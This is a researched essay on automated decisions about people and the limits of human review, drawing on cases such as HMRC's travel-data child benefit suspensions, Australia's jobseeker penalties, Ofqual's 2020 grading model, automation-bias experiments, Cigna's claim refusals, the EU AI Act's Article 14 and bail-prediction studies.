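A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the childcare benefit scandal could happen again unless officials changed how they thought about people's constitutional rights (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The Dutch privacy regulator found that public bodies, including the police and some municipalities, had kept using discriminatory algorithms throughout 2023 (The Parliament, *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had called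 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### The same letter to different families

A program that works only from records usually can't predict how much its decision will hurt somebody. Between August and October 2025 the UK's tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines what went wrong.

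The Home Office compared the names of claimants with passenger data from airlines and gave HMRC a list of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC immediately stopped their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. By April 2026 it had found 38% of them ineligible, confirmed that 37% were eligible, and cleared another 22% because payroll records showed that they were working in the UK. The rest were still waiting for a final answer.

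Airlines had recorded who intended to fly, not who flew. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family on the list had never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border seemed never to have returned.

HMRC had tested the scheme in 2024 and considered the results strong. In that trial, staff checked payroll records before suspending anyone's payments, which removed about one match in eight. For the full scheme, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process, because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available and the check was too difficult for temporary workers. But even in the trial, 39% of the claimants whose payments were suspended were eligible.

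HMRC tolerated that rate partly because it expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden". That may have been roughly right for a family with savings, which can wait for child benefit, now £27.05 a week for one child. But a critic quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* said that for a poor household even a short suspension could mean missed rent, debt or a visit to a food bank. The paperwork was also long, with a 14-page form of 73 questions for anyone whose trip had been to a country in the European Economic Area.

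The 14,156 claimants whom HMRC cleared or confirmed as eligible are about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families who receive child benefit. HMRC had correctly predicted that the scheme would wrongly affect less than 1% of recipients. That percentage does not measure how a suspension affected each family.

The matching compared lists and showed no sign of using AI. HMRC also says that it used no automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments themselves. But once staff no longer checked payroll records first, they made each decision with little evidence about where the claimant lived beyond the match itself.

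### Eight missed obligations

Another Australian system shows how minor judgements about one person can add up. Jobseekers on benefits must meet obligations such as attending appointments and applying for jobs, and can get a demerit point for missing one without a valid reason. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a jobseeker with five demerits whom officials consider capable of meeting her obligations enters a "penalty zone". There, the next failure costs her a week's payment and the one after that, two weeks'. A third failure ends her payments, and she must wait four weeks before they can start again.

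By that route, a claimant loses the benefit after eight failures. Each finding may look trivial, but suppose one in ten is wrong, perhaps because the bus broke down and nobody recorded it. If such mistakes are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight findings is wrong. Often they won't be independent. A woman with depression may miss all eight appointments for the same reason, and anyone who considers each one separately may never notice.

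The total, described as "persistent non-compliance", is also a judgement about what sort of person she is, whereas a single point records only that she missed an appointment.

At some points in the framework, somebody should check whether the jobseeker has a good excuse. Private job agencies make some of these checks, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigates how well the government oversees them. In April 2022 Australia changed the law so that officials could choose not to cancel a payment, which required them to consider the jobseeker's circumstances. But nobody updated the computer system to match, so it kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people lost their payments before the government paused these cancellations in July 2024.

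The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful and warned that losing a payment already below the poverty line could be catastrophic. The harm again came from a simple programmed rule, not AI. In August 2026 the employment department, DEWR, was still publishing updates on its work to make the framework lawful.

### Grades for exams nobody sat

Some questions about people have no correct answer for a program to find. In 2020 the governments of the UK closed schools because of the pandemic and cancelled the summer exams. Students still needed grades, but nobody could know how well a particular student would have done.

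England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For most classes, its statistical model then worked out how many of each grade the school should get, based mainly on the school's past results and on how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The students received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

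Suppose the best chemistry student at a school in the previous three years got a B. An outstanding student whom her teachers ranked first this year would probably get a B too. The model gave a sensible estimate of the school's overall results, but universities would read her grade as a measure of her.

The grading model lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by one or more grades, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. After protests, the authorities in all four parts of the UK replaced the calculated results with grades based on what schools had submitted. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that the exam regulators had acted honestly. The regulators' analyses showed that gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged groups had not widened overall. But people had reviewed few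 individual results before publication, and the Office considered it predictable that students with grades far below their teachers' predictions would complain.

Ofqual's model used conventional statistics, not AI in the usual sense. It seemed routine partly because examiners use statistics every year to decide how many marks earn each grade. In a normal year, though, those marks are for answers the student has written.

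Returning to human judgement also disadvantaged students from earlier years who were competing for the same university places, because the share of A-level entries in England awarded an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

### Undoing, appealing and referring

UNESCO wants humans to make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse, which suggests leaving reversible decisions to machines. Nearly every decision in these cases could formally be reversed. Australia cancelled the debts it had calculated by averaging, HMRC restored and backdated payments, and students received the grades their teachers had given them. But cancelling a debt doesn't undo what someone did to pay it or bring back anyone who died. By the time students received their new grades, universities had been filling places for days. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of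 £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each.

A better approach is to delay the effect. Since March 2026 HMRC has given claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends anything, so an innocent family caught by a false match has to do some paperwork but keeps its income. One more month of payments to the 9,010 claimants HMRC found ineligible would have cost just over £1 million at the current rate for one child, compared with the £60 million it estimates the first round of enquiries saved.

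Appeals, another common remedy, can't help people who don't know they have been judged. The Dutch tax authority kept secret blacklists of possible fraudsters for two decades, according to a Politico article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. People on the lists couldn't find out why they were there, and being listed raised their risk scores for childcare benefit. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that parents faced opaque legal procedures and had no effective remedy.

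Even a successful appeal may correct one case and leave the method in place. Australian tribunals ruled against income averaging many times while Robodebt was running, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, but the government kept using it on everyone else. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) addresses this problem. Besides a clear way to seek review, it recommends that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions, so that independent experts can examine them, and consider creating a body to audit such systems.

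Making appeals easier also helps people who don't deserve to win. In late 2025 HMRC began letting claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some people who had emigrated may have kept their benefit. With sums this small, sparing families the 73 questions seems worth the lost money, but that would be harder to accept if each false claim cost £50,000.

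A third remedy is to let the machine handle clear cases and refer uncertain ones to a person, but this works only if the machine can identify the uncertain cases. Robodebt's income averaging produced an exact figure for everybody, with nothing to mark the doubtful ones. An airline booking may look the same in the records whether a family flew to Spain or spent the evening in hospital. The travel data did not show which matches were doubtful, and HMRC's payroll check worked because it brought in new information.

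Some programs estimate their own confidence, but even an accurate estimate can leave many errors uncaught. Suppose a program is 99% sure of its answer in each of a million cases and is right 99% of the time. If it refers a case to a person only when it is less than 95% sure, it will refer none of them and get 10,000 wrong.

Referring some cases to people can also be unfair to those whose cases the machine still decides. Ofqual's model was unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' grades for those classes. Teachers were generally more generous than the model, and private schools have more small classes, so their students gained more from the exception.

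### Who sorts the cases?

Dividing cases between machines and people also raises a problem of principle. Suppose a benefits agency wants a program to handle trivial cases and officials to handle serious ones. Somebody has to sort the cases. If officials read every file to sort them, they do much of the work that the program was supposed to save.

If a program does the sorting, it determines who gets a human decision. It might mark a sick woman's claim as routine because her doctor's letter is missing from the file, and another program might then stop her payments. Marking her claim as routine would therefore be a serious judgement about her, which the judgement clause would forbid a machine to make. The agency could let the program sort only the easy cases, but somebody would still have to pick those out, which raises the same problem.

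This regress ends if the agency can sort cases without judging anyone. It could, for example, send every proposal to stop or cut a payment to an official. A program can easily recognise such a proposal because it only has to check what will happen to the money. But officials will then spend time on obvious cases, such as payments to people who have died. The agency also has to include the earlier steps that lead to a cut. A demerit point doesn't reduce anyone's payment by itself, so a rule that covered only payment cuts would leave most of the Australian jobseeker's eight failures to the machine.

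Another option is to let machines decide in people's favour but not against them. After checking payroll records, HMRC restored 5,327 payments without asking the families for anything. Few people would have minded if a program had done this by itself, because a wrong approval costs the public some money but doesn't leave an innocent family without money.

Letting a program approve the obvious cases works for benefits because one family's approval doesn't reduce what another family gets. It doesn't work for job applications, university places or donated livers, where accepting one person means turning somebody else away. A program that picks the obvious winners there has to compare people, and its choices also determine who competes for what is left.

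## Whether human review works

The rule lets a machine advise as long as a person decides, but this protects people only if that person sometimes rejects the machine's advice, and for good reasons. For example, a benefits agency that sends every proposed cut to an official assumes that the official will sometimes refuse.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a loan officer reviews the refusal of the woman whose score is 590 because a thief borrowed money in her name. To correct the mistake, the officer needs time to read the file, and the file has to contain something the score left out, such as a police report of the theft. The officer also needs the authority to approve the loan despite the score, and she has to be willing to disagree with a system she knows is usually right.

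Human review doesn't work if the officer lacks time, information, authority or appropriate scepticism. An officer who sees only the score can't discover the theft, however much time she has. Even when she finds the police report, she can't help if her manager rejects every exception. A bank can provide time, information and authority if it is willing to pay for them, but it can't just order its staff to be sceptical to the right degree.

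Automation bias takes two forms. People act on a machine's wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine didn't raise an alarm. Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine. A reviewer who did that would add errors the machine hadn't made.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people decided whether to fire missiles in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried.

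After participants gave an answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible. But nobody told them that its advice was random, or whether any of their answers were right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
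| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed the decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference in the first experiment. Even when a plain machine only displayed its verdict as text, people switched their answers 65.1% of the time.

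On average, participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and they couldn't check them because the symbol had disappeared. Someone unsure of what she saw might sensibly defer to a machine she believes can read images. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

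So these experiments are most relevant to reviewers who have only a vague impression to compare with the machine's answer, such as a loan officer who sees only a score rather than the full file. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and want researchers to repeat such tests with soldiers, police and medical staff.

### Nine countries and a military academy

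In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aeroplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, participants then got advice, sometimes wrong, from what they were told was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

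When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of people switching their answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who trust AI because they know a little about it but haven't yet learned where it fails. If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers more likely to accept bad advice from AI.

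The curve measures how often people switched, though, whether or not switching was a mistake. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were about the same age and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

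The cadets also took account of how well the adviser had been tested, as a good reviewer should. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the other group hardly distinguished between the two.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates how often people distrusted the algorithm's good advice, because the number of rounds counted suggests that it includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

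Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the others in 2022, and the cadets were much better at identifying planes in the practice rounds. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey, so their results may not hold for tired officers in a war.

People seem to be more wary when a machine's advice is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But a list of targets or a fraud score looks like information rather than moral advice, so it may not make people wary. The participants were also reporting their own reasons, and people often don't notice how much an algorithm has influenced them.

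### Doctors, judges and police

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from a machine's bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with training in AI, a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those who got correct advice. Every doctor received advice, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice doing harm and how much from good advice helping.

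Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs to check it. Polish researchers reported in 2025 that experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of running a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received a computer-generated risk report. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues reported in 2025 that the reports didn't significantly improve decisions about cash bail.

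*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects other evidence from courts and police. London police officers trusted live facial recognition too much, believing its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges, in contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and introduced a bias of their own by often treating Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score.

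Laboratory studies can't show how people review a machine's work over months. Holbrook's robot disagreed half the time, but a real system may be right hundreds of times in a row before it makes a mistake, and research on automation bias has found that people miss more errors when a machine is consistently accurate. Participants also have no manager counting how many files they close. But they can't phone a claimant or ask a colleague, and they won't have to explain a mistake to anyone. Real reviewers could therefore do better or worse than participants.

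### Seconds for each target

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call about a system called Lavender. They said the army used it in Gaza to generate tens of thousands of "human targets" whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad (+972 Magazine, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*).

According to the officers cited by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The army knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. The officers said they nevertheless spent only seconds on each target, 20 by one officer's account, mostly confirming that it was a man. Fortune could not verify these claims, and none of the officers was named. The Conversation notes that one officer told the Guardian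 the machine "made it easier" to carry out many strikes.

The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had chosen to accept.

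If the officers are right, the review had almost no chance of working. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 had 3,700 errors. Checking that the target was a man would catch the women among them, but not a male civil defence worker mistaken for a fighter. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders' threshold mattered more than the officers' haste, much as the bank's cut-off of 600 matters more than the clerk who applies it. A human approved the strikes under either account, so a lethal clause that requires only human approval would have allowed them.

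### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of the health insurer Cigna. Laws in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx software checked each treatment against the diagnoses for which the company would pay for it. When they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to be refused.

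According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. "We literally click and submit", a former Cigna doctor said, adding that it took ten seconds to do 50.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test, which showed that a patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

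Cigna called the report misleading. The company says PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks. It also says that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

Patients sued Cigna. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides state their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the company's policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. The judge had dismissed the patients' main claim, for unpaid benefits, but let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them and California's unfair competition law. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order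 to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that both sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, so no court had yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

Cigna's best defence is that matching codes doesn't need much judgement. A doctor may add nothing when refusing a chemical peel that the policy plainly doesn't cover. But then the doctor's signature misleads patients about how their claims were reviewed. Van Terheyden's claim did need judgement, and it got that only from someone who opened his file.

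### When review makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some emphasize officials' discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight that any of them call for.

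He argues that the policies also do harm by giving a "false sense of security". An agency that admits its algorithm makes mistakes can still introduce it by promising that a human will check the results. If the checks don't work, the promise has helped bring a bad system into use, and the official who missed the error may take the blame for it.

Green's clearest example is a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, but let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no use if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, the court's worries about its quality still apply, despite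 the judge's discretion.

Green would bar agencies from using algorithms for some purposes. For other purposes, an agency would first have to show that the algorithm is reliable enough for the decision and that people make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers would test this on members of the public, and then on the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

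This is a much better standard than assuming that review works, but it is lopsided. An agency would have to prove that its staff do well with the algorithm, but not that they do well without it. If unaided officials were making terrible decisions, people would keep suffering from them during the tests. Some of Green's evidence is positive. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His test would have the advantage of letting systems like that one through.

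Poor human review could be a reason to keep machines out of serious judgements, but it could equally be a reason to remove the reviewer and let the machine decide alone. Green accepts the second option for decisions that need little discretion, if the algorithm is trustworthy. Susienka would object that nobody then bears the moral weight of the decision. Her argument supports human review only if the reviewer thinks about the case, because nobody bears that weight when a doctor signs 50 refusals in ten seconds either.

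### What makes review better

Some popular remedies do little good. Green reports studies in which explaining an algorithm's advice made people trust it more, even when it was wrong. Green also reports one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Making reviewers reach their own view before they see the machine's is more promising. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that push people to think a question through. Buçinca and colleagues found that such techniques reduced overreliance on AI in a task about planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants also gave their own answer first, and most dropped it when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer probably helps more when people have evidence they can recheck.

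Human review can also make a very accurate system worse, unless the reviewer is extremely accurate herself. In a hypothetical example, a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong. A careful official catches half of the mistakes but wrongly overturns 1% of the 990 correct decisions. She corrects five errors and adds about ten, so the people affected would have been better off without her.

Judging review by how often officials disagree with the machine, as some guidance does, can lead them to overturn correct decisions. If this official had to overturn 5% of the machine's decisions to prove that she was paying attention, at least 40 of the 50 she overturned would have been correct.

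Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes is more useful. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to test screeners and keep them used to finding things. A benefits agency could similarly mix files with known errors into its officials' work and publish how many they caught. This would help show whether reviewers were reading the files, though the agency would have to make sure that no claimant lost money because of a planted error.

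### What Article 14 asks

The EU's AI Act deals with human review mainly in Article 14, which will apply to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III from December 2027. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
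- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

These provisions cover some of what the loan officer needed, particularly information and the technical ability to override the machine, but not time. A maker can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the employer decides whether a reviewer gets two minutes or two hours for each file. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't set a minimum time either.

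Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law focuses on makers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also expect the duty to enable awareness of the bias to be hard to enforce. A regulator can check that a warning exists, but it can hardly check whether a tired official is thinking about it. The Act doesn't expressly require the kind of proof that Green wants, although a regulator might argue that nobody can call oversight effective without testing it.

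Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer independently missed half of the false matches, both would miss only a quarter. But reviewers who trust the machine for the same reason tend to miss the same false matches.

However, the requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities can arrest or deport somebody after a false match. Green recounts that police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

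## What the rule costs when machines judge better

Human review also harms people if the machine alone would have made fewer harmful mistakes. Defenders of the rule owe an explanation to those harmed by the extra mistakes, such as a man who sits in jail although he would have turned up for his trial, or a woman robbed by a defendant whom a judge released.

The rule lets machines advise, so to measure the harm it does, we should compare a machine deciding alone with a person who has the machine's advice, not with an unaided person. If the person accepts good advice and rejects bad advice, the rule does no harm and may even prevent some.

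### Bail in New York

Researchers have studied this loss most closely in bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. The decision depends largely on whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict risk from a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, then tested it on cases it had not seen. The program combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

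Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if a judge had released him. The researchers couldn't assume he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have jailed him for something the records leave out, such as a threat he made in court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for testing a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

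Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this because New York assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss court. The program can start with the lenient judge's 90 and pick the ten riskiest to jail. If six of those ten missed court, only 12 of the remaining 80 did. The program would then release as many people as the strict judge, but three fewer would miss court. The researchers know what all 80 did because the lenient judge released them.

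This method can't show what would happen to defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to make assumptions about those defendants' hidden risks, and tried several.

In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, a program could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without any more crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on judges and algorithms, that "crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Missing a court date is much less serious than a robbery, but Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

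The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed more people but didn't concentrate on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so a high-risk defendant arrested for something minor had a good chance of being released. A second program, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did, perhaps because it applied their usual standards more consistently.

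These results are a serious problem for anyone who thinks a human judge is the safe choice. But the cuts are the largest the simulations produced, and the judges in the comparison didn't have the program's advice.

### When judges overrule the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) comes closer to measuring what is lost under the rule, because the judges in the study did have an algorithm's advice. They decided bail in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, and saw a risk score and a recommendation but often overrode them. For each judge, the researchers estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate.

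On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, jailing more low-risk defendants in later cases. The study covered only 62 judges, so the better group is about six people and may not be typical of good judges elsewhere.

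The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, suggests that a machine can judge worse than a person. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) estimates from the trial's 1,891 cases that the risk score, deciding alone, would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on defendants who weren't white. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and it too was needlessly harsh.

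Those results came from interim data, and the researchers presented them mainly to illustrate their method. An earlier analysis of the trial, Imai, Jiang and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that seeing the score made the judge stricter towards men rated as risky and more lenient towards women.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different tools and different judges. The Dane County score is a simple formula with nine inputs, and Llama 3 is now far behind the best models. Many tools in American courts are also fairly weak. According to research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collected, when one defendant got into trouble after release and another didn't, the tools courts use before trial rate the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A court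 can't assume that its software is as good as the program Kleinberg and colleagues built.

Advice can also change what judges are willing to do. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Her explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases a man against the algorithm's advice may be blamed if he attacks someone, but she can put some of the blame on the algorithm if it recommended his release. A court might therefore get some of the machine's benefit while a person still decides.

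### Diagnosing hard cases

The gap between people and machines may be larger in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI system called MAI-DxO. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of clinical experts.

In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues began each simulated case with a short summary that didn't give away the diagnosis. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests. A program called the gatekeeper answered from the full case report, or made up a realistic result if the report didn't contain one. Another program compared the final diagnosis with the right answer and scored it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

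Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who could consult reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The physicians in the comparison were generalists, though hospitals normally send the hardest cases to specialists or teams. 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), on the South Korean news site inews24, mentions this criticism. It applies less to the emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also didn't show whether patients would get better. Microsoft plans to study the system in a hospital. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports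 on a separate study in *Science*, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital found that an AI model also diagnosed patients better than doctors did.

The judgement clause doesn't stop machines from diagnosing patients, because a diagnosis isn't a moral judgement. Microsoft's study is more relevant to broader versions of the rule, such as UNESCO's, which covers life and death decisions in general. Even under those versions, a doctor could ask the AI for its diagnosis and accept it. The harm from the rule would then depend on how often doctors rejected the AI's correct diagnoses. The study can't be used to estimate that, because its physicians worked without the AI.

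If doctors did reject many correct diagnoses, insisting that they make the final decision would be hard to defend. A patient with a rare infection wants to know what is wrong with her, and knowing that a human was responsible for the wrong answer would be little comfort.

### Which mistakes are fair

Better accuracy doesn't always justify letting a machine decide, because it doesn't show who bears the remaining mistakes. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, the program in the Wisconsin sentencing case.

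In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. COMPAS's maker, now called Equivant, replied that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate. Of those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

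Both sides' figures were correct. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 defendants shows how this can happen. In the first group 400 people will reoffend, and in the second 200 will. The program labels each defendant high or low risk.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 360 of 600 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
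| Low-risk people who reoffend | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The program is equally calibrated for both groups, which means that people with the same label are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to. But among people who won't reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in the second. This is because a larger share of the first group will reoffend, so a calibrated program has to label more of that group high-risk, and 40% of the people who get that label don't reoffend.

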